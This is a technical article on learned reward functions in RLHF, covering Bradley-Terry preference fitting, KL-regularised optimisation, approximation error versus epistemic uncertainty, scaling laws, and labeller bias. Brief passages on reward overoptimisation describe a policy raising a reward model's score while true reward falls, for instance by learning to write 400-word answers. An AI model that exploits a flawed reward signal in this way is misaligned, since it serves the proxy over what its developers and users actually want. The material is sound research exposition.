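# Approximation error and epistemic uncertainty in learned reward functions: what a larger reward model can and cannot correct

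## How a reward function is learned from labels

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human judgements, that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour or answers. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A chess program does not need one, since the rules determine who has won, but a program that drafts condolence letters does, because no rule separates a good letter from a clumsy one. Most people can still tell which of two letters they would rather receive. Developers train the reward model on such judgements and then adjust a second system, the policy, until the policy's behaviour scores highly.

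The policy learns from the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores can affect what it learns. The scores may be wrong because the network is too small to represent what people want, or because nobody labelled the kind of input it now has to score.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out the approach as a general research direction. It separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and assumed that for many tasks a person can judge an outcome more easily than produce it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's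 scores. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers usually see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, rather than grading each answer. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends acknowledging the delay politely and giving a reasonable explanation. The other recommends saying you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. The labeller picks the polite one, and the pair goes into the dataset. The choice of pairs limits what a network can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected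 answer is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects choices to scores. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that labellers choose A about 82% of the time. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half.

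The formula follows from a simple model of the labeller, which Zeng and colleagues take from the older literature on discrete choice. The labeller perceives each answer's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the labeller's choices have exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The model therefore includes label noise, the random variation in the judgements people give on the same input.

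Fitting the network means adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising label changes the parameters much more than an expected one. This is logistic regression on differences in reward. The network is normally an existing language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Lambert notes that developers usually run through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

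The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 82%. Since the two answers always share a prompt, any amount that depends only on the prompt also cancels. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a unique reward function, and researchers have to set the zero point by convention. For instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model so that the unoptimised policy's answers score 0 on average. This choice is harmless because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change their ranking. Labels also leave some freedom in the scores of inputs unlike any labelled one, and that freedom can change rankings.

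The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single score for each answer. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert lists such intransitive preferences among the ways practice departs from theory, along with preferences that drift over a long labelling session. The true reward, the score function that the reward model is meant to learn, is therefore an idealisation, but it is useful because it defines what counts as an error in the reward model.

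### Optimising a policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, developers look for a policy whose answers score well without straying too far from the policy they started with. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the new one. The usual objective is to maximise

average score of π's answers − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from its starting point. For a given prompt,

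D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all possible answers y. In words: take each answer, find the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy puts its weight on answers that the old one seldom gave. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

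The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer y a probability exactly proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's score. With β = 0.5, scoring 1.5 above another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by e³, or about 20. This factor is the same whether the extra 1.5 reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model because there are too many possible answers. Developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters in small steps towards higher scores. Best-of-n selection is simpler and does not train the policy. It draws n answers from the starting policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

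*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of how selection changes a policy. There are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores one above the other. Best-of-4 returns the lower-scoring answer only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 1/16. The new probabilities are therefore 15/16 and 1/16, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.46 nats.

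Many papers instead use the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which the literature had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the toy case, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is usually true of long free text but not of yes-or-no questions. Gao and colleagues used it to put best-of-1,000 at roughly 6 nats and best-of-60,000 at roughly 10, so sixty times as many draws add about 4 nats of divergence.

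KL divergence works well for measuring the amount of optimisation when only one optimiser is involved. Gao and colleagues used it to chart overoptimisation, in which further optimisation raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls. They warn against using it to compare optimisers. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. This could happen because a policy's wording can change a great deal without affecting any score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

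### Three functions and the gaps between them

We need three functions to explain where a reward model's error comes from. Each takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.

- The true reward, r*.
- The best function in the model class, r_H. The model class, H, is the set of all reward functions that a network of a given size and design can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. "Best" means closest to r*, here in the sense of the smallest average squared difference over some stated distribution of inputs.
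- The trained function, r̂, which is what the developers actually get from a finite set of labels.

For any single input the total error splits exactly:

r* − r̂ = (r* − r_H) + (r_H − r̂).

Suppose an answer's true reward is 3.0, the best function in the class gives it 2.6, and the trained function gives it 4.1. The limits of the class account for an underestimate of 0.4, and training on the available labels accounts for an overestimate of 1.5, so the score is 1.1 too high. The developers see only the score of 4.1, not these errors. Unlimited labels would bring the score down to 2.6, and a larger class could close the remaining gap of 0.4.

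The gap between r* and r_H is approximation error. It comes from the network's size and design, and would remain even with unlimited labels. For example, a network that can only score answers in proportion to their length cannot represent a reward that rises up to 200 words and then falls.

The gap between r_H and r̂ comes mainly from limited labels. With few labels, the function that fits them best may not be the one closest to the truth, and label noise makes this more likely because a small sample does not average it out. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a paper on predicting a model's own errors, adds finite computing resources for training as another cause. It also points out that a network may not use all of its capacity, since early stopping and the training procedure itself favour some functions over others. Training may therefore reach only some of the functions the network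 can represent. H here means all the functions the network can represent, so a failure to reach r_H counts towards the gap between r_H and r̂, even though a shortage of labels did not cause it.

The best function depends on the distribution of inputs. A small network may have to sacrifice accuracy on rare answers to do well on common ones, and the parameters that are best for the starting policy's answers may be poor for an optimised policy's. Leike and colleagues write that with infinite data "from the right distribution" and enough capacity, one can learn the correct reward function, if need be as a lookup table. In practice, they write, one has to ask separately whether the network can represent the reward, whether a reasonable amount of data is enough to learn it, and whether the network generalises correctly.

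### Words that different authors use differently

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. Label noise is aleatoric in this sense. The paper illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look the word up in a dictionary and has no way to learn the result of the toss in advance.

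Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into "model uncertainty", the gap between the true function and the best one in the class, and "approximation uncertainty", the gap between the best one in the class and the trained one. They count both as epistemic because both reflect a lack of knowledge that a better class or more data could in principle remedy. Their "approximation uncertainty" is therefore the gap that approximation error, as defined above, leaves out.

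*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses "approximation error" for the fact that a reward model trained on a finite set of preferences often misrepresents what people prefer. A reader who took the term to mean error from a limited model class would conclude that a larger network is the remedy, but the paper attributes the error to finite data.

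From here on, approximation error means only the error of r_H, the best function in the class. Epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about the reward that remains because the labels do not determine it, and that more labels in the right place would reduce. This definition is narrower than Hüllermeier and Waegeman's because it excludes uncertainty that comes from the limits of the class. Epistemic uncertainty also differs from the gap between r_H and r̂, which is an error of one particular trained function. A trained function can happen to be right about an input whose reward the labels do not determine, but that reward is still uncertain.

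The worked examples in later sections label each input with a numerical score, such as 3, although real datasets mostly contain comparisons. Using scores shortens the arithmetic and removes the arbitrary zero point. Comparisons between the same inputs would not resolve any ambiguity that the scores leave, because two reward functions that agree on the score of every labelled input also give the same Bradley-Terry probability to every comparison between those inputs.

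The claim to be tested is that making a reward model larger shrinks its approximation error towards zero but does not remove epistemic uncertainty about inputs unlike any that people have labelled. If so, even a very large reward model can give such inputs badly wrong scores, and correcting them requires more information about the true reward.

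## Error from limited expressive power

Approximation error is the average squared gap between the true reward and the best function in the model class H:

approximation error of H = minimum over f in H of E[(r*(x) − f(x))²].

Here x is a prompt together with an answer, and E is the average over the stated distribution of inputs. The formula depends on that distribution but not on the number of labels.

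### A worked example

Suppose answers differ only in length. Let x be the length in units of 200 words, and let the true reward be r*(x) = x(2 − x) for x between 0 and 2. An empty answer earns 0, a 200-word answer earns 1, and a 400-word answer earns 0 again. The developers have unlimited noiseless labels, spread evenly over this range.

The first reward model can represent only straight lines, a + bx. Because r* is symmetric about x = 1, tilting the line in either direction adds error, so the best line is flat. Its height is the average reward, ½∫₀²(2x − x²)dx = ½(4 − 8/3) = 2/3. Its mean squared error is the average of r*² minus the square of the average reward, 8/15 − 4/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, and more labels would not reduce it.

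The developers then add one parameter but no new labels, so the reward model can now represent any quadratic a + bx + cx². Setting a = 0, b = 2 and c = −1 reproduces r* exactly, so the approximation error is now zero.

Changing the distribution changes which line is best. Suppose three quarters of the answers are spread evenly below 200 words and one quarter evenly above. The best line is now 2/3 + (2/13)(x − 3/4), which slopes upwards because most answers lie where the true reward is rising. Its mean squared error is about 0.082, slightly lower than before. But its highest score, 0.86, goes to a 400-word answer whose true reward is 0. A policy optimised against it would learn to write 400 words every time, even if the line were fitted to unlimited labels at every length. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model is safe to optimise against, even when the only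 fault is a model class that is too small.

### Why the error falls as networks grow

If a larger class contains every function in a smaller one, its best function is at least as good as the smaller class's best. Every straight line is a quadratic with c = 0, and a network with extra hidden units can reproduce the smaller network by giving the new units' outputs zero weight. Approximation error therefore cannot rise along a series of nested classes, but it can stay the same. If the developers had added a term in (x − 1)³ instead of x², the error in the evenly spread case would have remained 4/45, because that curve is antisymmetric about x = 1 and cannot help to fit a symmetric reward. Networks of different designs need not be nested, so the one with more parameters may have the larger approximation error.

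Universal approximation theorems show that some families of networks can bring the error as close to zero as one likes. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proves that networks with one layer of hidden units can approximate virtually any function of practical interest to any desired accuracy, given enough hidden units. Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1.

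The meaning of "accuracy" depends on the function. If the function is continuous and its inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, some network is close to it at every input. For functions in general, Hornik and colleagues measured closeness under a probability distribution of inputs, and counted two functions as close if they are unlikely to differ by much. In this sense, a network could be wrong by 1,000 on half a percent of inputs and still be within 0.01 of the target. They also proved that n hidden units are enough to match any values exactly at n distinct inputs, which makes the network a lookup table of the kind Leike and colleagues had in mind.

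Reward models normally use the transformer, the design behind current language models, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that a transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed, bounded domain, even though it applies the same parameters at every position and relates tokens only in pairs. The result requires that the transformer also receive trainable information about each token's position. The key step was to show that the layers relating tokens to each other can give a word a different internal value in every context. For example, the network can treat the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" differently only if they end up with different values.

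These are existence proofs. Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires. Yun and colleagues' construction for separating contexts divides each input dimension into steps of width δ. It needs about (1/δ)^d layers, where d is the number of dimensions per token. With δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that is ten billion layers. Real networks presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

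The theorems also do not specify how many labels are needed to find the good function. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, studied functions that a network with n non-zero weights can approximate to within n^−α. They proved that, whatever the value of α, no method of reconstructing such functions from N exact values can guarantee a root-mean-square error that shrinks faster than roughly N^−(1/2 + 1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. If α = 4, ten times as many weights cut the approximation bound by a factor of 10,000, but when d is large, ten times as many samples guarantee at best about a threefold reduction in error. A function that a small network can approximate well can therefore still take many samples to learn. This is a worst-case result, and the true reward may be easier to learn than the hardest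 function in the set.

### A scaling law that separates parameters from data

The best-known measurements of how fast approximation error falls come from language modelling. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then fitted the formula

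L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The formula uses a decomposition like the one between r*, r_H and r̂. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best transformer with N parameters, which corresponds to approximation error. B/D^β is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. As N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/D^β, and only more data can reduce the part above E.

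The original estimates were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and training length, the two sets of unrounded estimates divide the loss as follows.

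| Estimates | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The parameter term hardly changes, while the data term falls by almost half. Under the newer estimates, halving the parameter term takes about seven times as many parameters. Unlimited parameters would lower the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.892, which still includes the data term of 0.075.

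Later work disputes the formula more than the practical advice that came with it, which was to increase parameters and training tokens in roughly equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice survives various changes to the original analysis. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the two-variable formula as a relatively poor fit to the same data. When it fitted each model size separately, the exponent on data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from some outliers. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found a poor fit at extreme values of N and D, and got better predictions for a larger model from a formula in which the two interact. That formula, from *Skaling* (2026), is

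L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

As N grows without limit, the loss here approaches E + (B/D^β)^k, so some loss from finite data remains in this version too. Both formulas have this property by construction. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the data term depends only on D, which has not been tested at unlimited N. Measurements support the assumption over the range of sizes that people have trained, though less well at the edges of that range.

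Extrapolation is even less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for other values of the five constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the values from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, these alternatives' predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. The figure of 1.892 is therefore better read as an illustration of how the formula works than as a forecast.

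In this law, L is an average over the same distribution of text that supplied the training tokens, so a small data term does not bound the error on kinds of text that are rare in that distribution. The law also describes next-token prediction rather than reward, so its exponents might not carry over to reward models.

### When training misses a good function

Training error here means the part of the gap between r_H and r̂ that arises because the optimiser does not reach the function in the class that best fits the labels. (Many textbooks use the term for something else, the average error on the training data.)

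The original fit of the scaling law is an example. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the losses over data points instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early, even though their five-parameter class contained a better curve. Even without that fault, the standard procedure, which starts an optimiser from thousands of different settings and keeps the best result, is unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei devised an algorithm that can certify the lowest possible fitting loss, and found that the standard procedure's losses were between 2% and 180% above this minimum on the four sets of runs. If fitting five parameters is this unreliable, one should not assume that training a network with billions finds the best function it can represent.

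Experiments with neural networks show a similar gap. *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (2020) tested networks on functions that they can, in theory, approximate very well, such as smooth ones. The trained networks did relatively poorly on these, although they matched the best existing methods on some other functions. The paper also showed that constructing the network differently can close the gap, but only up to the accuracy that existing methods already guarantee.

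Adding parameters does not necessarily reduce training error, because the optimiser may miss a better function that the larger class contains. Suppose a small network fits the labels better than a larger one that can represent every function the small one can. The larger network was then not trained well enough, because it can represent the same function, and the remedy is a better optimiser or longer training. If both networks fit the labels equally badly, the comparison is inconclusive, because both may be too small, both may have been trained badly, or the labels may contain noise that no function can fit.

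### Limits that lie outside the network

Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. This assumes that the network is learning the right target. A reward model learns from people's choices, and to recover people's values from those choices, developers need a theory of how people turn values into choices. If the theory is wrong, a perfect fit to the choices gives the wrong reward.

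Suppose labellers judge quality well but also favour the longer of two answers, as if it had an extra 0.5 of reward. Between two equally good answers, they pick the longer one about 62% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this preference counts as a real difference in reward, so a network with unlimited capacity and unlimited comparisons scores the longer answer 0.5 too high. A smaller network might fail to represent the bias exactly, in which case adding parameters makes the score worse in this respect.

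In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much harm a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can do when rewards are inferred from demonstrations, where people show what to do instead of comparing answers. The learner assumes a model of how a person with given values acts, and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the assumed model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

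Their first result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of human behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when each demonstration is the action that person was most likely to take.

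In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. People with θ below 0.001 value low numbers, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from one tiny interval. If that interval lies around 0.9 and the learner sees someone choose 0.9, it concludes that the person values high numbers, even though the quirk makes a θ near zero a far better explanation. The overall divergence from the model can still be small, because the interval can be so narrow that the person almost never picks from it.

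Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the construction places the quirk exactly on the observed actions. They also proved a bound on the reward error that holds when the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real person and the assumed model. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the assumed and the real behaviour, where c measures how strong the concavity is.

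Their experiments supported this. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, they gave the demonstrator biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about controlling chance events. Small divergences between the assumed model and the demonstrator's behaviour led to small reward errors. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to these people's behaviour.

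The reassurance is harder to apply to neural reward models. The rewards in these experiments had a single unknown parameter, such as the location of the landing pad. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any score. Strong concavity would then require the parameters halfway between the two arrangements to make every action more probable, which is impossible because probabilities must add up to one. The bound therefore does not cover such networks, although a similar bound on the scores might hold. Either way, reducing this error requires a better model of the person, which adding parameters to the reward function does not provide.

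A reward model is also limited by information missing from its input. Suppose a prompt asks for a dose of painkiller without giving the patient's age. One answer has a true reward of 1 if the patient is an adult and −1 if the patient is a child, and the two cases are equally common. Lahlou and colleagues divide the expected squared error at an input into the variance of the target there and the squared gap between the prediction and the target's mean. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so a network that predicts 0 eliminates the gap but still has an expected squared error of 1, however large the network is. If the labellers know the patient's age but the network's input omits it, their judgements will look like label noise to the developers, who may wrongly conclude that the error can't be reduced, when adding the age to the input would remove it.

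Labellers who disagree cause a similar problem. Suppose 60% of labellers value answer A above answer B by 2, and the other 40% value B above A by 2. Labellers then choose A about 58% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives A an advantage of about 0.31. This matches neither group's values, and more parameters or more comparisons from the same population would only reproduce it more precisely. A network that also received information about who was judging could represent both groups, but somebody would still have to choose which scores the policy should optimise. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

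## Error from missing labels

With unlimited labels at every length, the quadratic reward model in the earlier example recovers the true reward, x(2 − x), exactly. Now suppose the developers have only two labels: an empty answer earns 0 and a 200-word answer earns 1. Every quadratic of the form

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)

fits both labels, whatever the value of c. The true reward has c = −1, which gives a 400-word answer 0. With c = 1, the same answer would score 4. The approximation error is zero because the class contains the right function, but the labels don't single that function out.

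### The compatible set and its width

The compatible set, V, contains all functions in the model class that fit the labels to within a stated tolerance ε:

V = {f in H : |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every labelled input xᵢ}.

Its width at an input x is the highest score any member gives x minus the lowest. This is one definition of the epistemic uncertainty at x.

If ε = 0 and the class allows values of c from −2 to 2, the width is 4|x(x − 1)|. This is 0 at the two labelled lengths, 1 at 100 words and 8 at 400 words, where the scores range from −2 to 6. An exact third label at either 100 or 400 words would leave only c = −1 and bring the width to zero at every length, because three points determine a quadratic. But if the label at 100 words is accurate only to within 0.05, c can lie anywhere between −1.2 and −0.8. The width is then 0.1 at 100 words but grows to 0.8 at 400, which is further from the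 labels.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the case ε = 0 under its older name, the version space. Each label permanently removes the functions that don't match it, so the width never grows as labels accumulate. This approach requires noiseless labels and a class that contains the true reward. If the class contains only straight lines, the two labels leave a single function, f(x) = x. The width is then zero everywhere, even though this line assigns a 400-word answer a reward of 2 instead of 0. A small width therefore shows that the remaining functions agree, which is reassuring only if the class is adequate.

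### A probability distribution over reward functions

The other definition is Bayesian. The developers start with a prior, p(f), which states how plausible each reward function is before they see any labels. The labels turn it into a posterior:

p(f | labels) ∝ p(f) × p(labels | f).

The last factor is the probability of the observed labels if f were the true reward. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability for comparisons. The epistemic uncertainty at x is the variance of f(x) under the posterior.

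*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives a reason for using the variance. If someone must predict a single score and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean, and its expected loss is the variance. Other losses lead to other measures. For example, if the prediction is a probability distribution and the loss is −log P, the lowest expected loss is the entropy.

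In the length example, suppose the posterior spreads evenly over values of c from −2 to 2. A 400-word answer scores 2 + 2c, so its mean score is 2 and its variance is 16/3, or about 5.3. Now suppose the labels stay the same but the developers' prior changes, leaving 99% of the posterior probability on c = −1 and 1% on c = 2. The mean is 0.06 and the variance only 0.36, although the two remaining functions still differ by 6 at that length.

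If the posterior puts all its weight on the compatible set, the variance at x is at most a quarter of the squared width. It reaches this maximum when half the weight lies at each extreme. Zero width therefore implies zero variance, but a small variance doesn't imply a small width, because the posterior may put little weight on the extreme functions. With noisy labels, almost every function keeps some posterior probability, so the tolerance ε sets how badly a function can fit the labels and still count as compatible.

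Hüllermeier and Waegeman note an argument that sets represent ignorance better than a single distribution does. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of one half. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes a compromise that starts from several priors, updates each one on the labels, and keeps the whole range of results. With the two cases above, the expected score of a 400-word answer would range from 0.06 to 2, which shows the effect of the prior.

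Posterior variance also misses approximation error. Lahlou and colleagues trained a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves, on points at both ends of an interval. In the unlabelled middle, the true curve ran well outside the method's uncertainty band. This can happen when the method's assumptions about the curve are wrong, because the posterior includes only functions that those assumptions allow.

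### Covered and uncovered regions

Labeled inputs come from some source, such as answers the starting policy writes to users' prompts. A region of the input space is covered if that source sometimes produces inputs there, and uncovered otherwise. More labels from the same source will narrow the compatible set in a covered region, even one that has no labels yet, but they may not narrow it at all in an uncovered region.

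Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. There are two kinds of input, and all the training labels are fair coin flips for the first kind. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label of the second kind. The chance that this second label is 1 remains one half no matter how many labels of the first kind a learner sees, but a single label of the second kind would reveal it.

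In a noisier version, labels of the second kind match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. Young measures epistemic uncertainty as the amount that knowing the bit would reduce uncertainty about the next label of the second kind. This amount starts at 0.37 nats, and labels of the first kind do not change it. Ten labels of the second kind reduce it to below about 0.006 nats.

Young also considers a source that rarely reaches the second kind of input. If one label in 10,000 falls there, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,800 labels, and at most about 5% remains after 100,000. In general, if a fraction η of the labels falls in a region, developers need roughly 1/η labels in total before the uncertainty there drops much below that of a region with no labels.

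The example assumes that the two kinds of input are unrelated, which is often untrue of human preferences. People who dislike rudeness in emails probably dislike it in legal letters too. If every function in the class builds in such a connection, labels on emails will narrow the compatible set for legal letters, just as the label at 100 words did for answers of 400 words. Young's proof shows that a large number of labels cannot replace such a connection, but not how often real reward models lack one.

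More labels from the covered region can slightly raise Young's measure. In an experiment with Gaussian processes, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the labels increased from 2 to 32. Whether such a rise is possible depends on the measure, and the width can never grow. The posterior variance of a score may rise after a surprising label, but it can't rise on average over the labels that the developers' beliefs predict.

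### How an average hides a rare region

Suppose one answer in 10,000 concerns dangerous drug interactions. The developers collect 5,000 labels from the same source, so there is a 61% chance that none of them concerns this topic. The trained reward model is wrong by 0.2 on ordinary answers. On a confident but dangerous answer about drug interactions, it gives a score of 3 when the true reward is −3. Its mean squared error is

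0.9999 × 0.2² + 0.0001 × 6² = 0.0436.

The square root of this is 0.209, compared with 0.2 if the reward model made only its ordinary errors. The rare answers therefore hardly affect the average, although the squared error on them is 900 times larger. The developers may not notice even this small difference, because a test set of 1,000 answers from the same source has a 90% chance of containing none about drug interactions. The measured error would then be exactly 0.2.

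The average is accurate for the distribution it describes, but it becomes misleading if a policy starts to produce the rare answers more often. The developers could see the problem from the width at those answers, which is at least 6 if the compatible set contains both the true reward and the trained function.

### Label noise

Label noise remains even when the reward is fully known. When r* is 1.5 higher for answer A than for answer B, as in the earlier example, about 18% of labels still favour B. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, likewise holds that someone who knew the exact probability of every possible label for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several labels were likely.

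Noise makes each label less informative, but it averages out over many labels. From 100 independent comparisons of A and B, developers can estimate the difference in reward with a standard error of about 0.26. From 10,000, the standard error is about 0.026. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the noise correctly, the estimate approaches the true difference of 1.5 as the number of comparisons grows.

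A prediction of 50% can come from noise or from ignorance. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a common way to separate the two using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. Noise is the average entropy the label would have if the reward function were known, and epistemic uncertainty is the rest of the prediction's entropy. If A and B are known to be equally good, the whole bit is noise. If A is equally likely to be 3 better or 3 worse than B, the total is still one bit, but only 0.28 of it is noise and 0.72 is epistemic. More labels on this second pair would soon show which answer is better, while labels on the first would keep splitting evenly.

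### Systematically mistaken labels

Some errors do not average out. Suppose labellers compare two programs by reading them, a tidy one with a subtle bug and an untidy one that is correct. Seventy per cent miss the bug and choose the tidy program, although all of them would choose the correct one if they knew about the bug.

With 11 labels, the majority has about an 8% chance of picking the correct program. With 101 labels, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. As the number of labels grows, the Bradley-Terry estimate approaches an advantage of 0.85 for the program with the bug. Epistemic uncertainty about the score, measured by the posterior variance, shrinks towards zero around this wrong value, so the developers become more confident in the mistake. To correct it, they need better labels, for instance from people who have run both programs.

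In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note the same problem in methods that infer a person's reward from behaviour, where repeated poor choices can mislead a method that expects only random errors.

### What comparisons cannot settle

Even unlimited, error-free labels may leave part of the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which parts different kinds of data leave undetermined. They study tasks with many steps, where each step earns a reward. A trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of steps, earns the sum of these rewards, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step.

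For any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, we can add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward of every step. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the start. If Φ has the same value k in every starting situation, every total falls by k and no comparison between complete trajectories changes. These added terms are the many-step version of the additive constant that cancels when labellers compare two answers to the same prompt.

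Such ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it matters only if the remaining reward functions lead to different results in the intended use, and changing the constant does not alter which policy is best. Labels that compare single steps with doing nothing, which earns a total of zero, would also remove the ambiguity by determining the constant.

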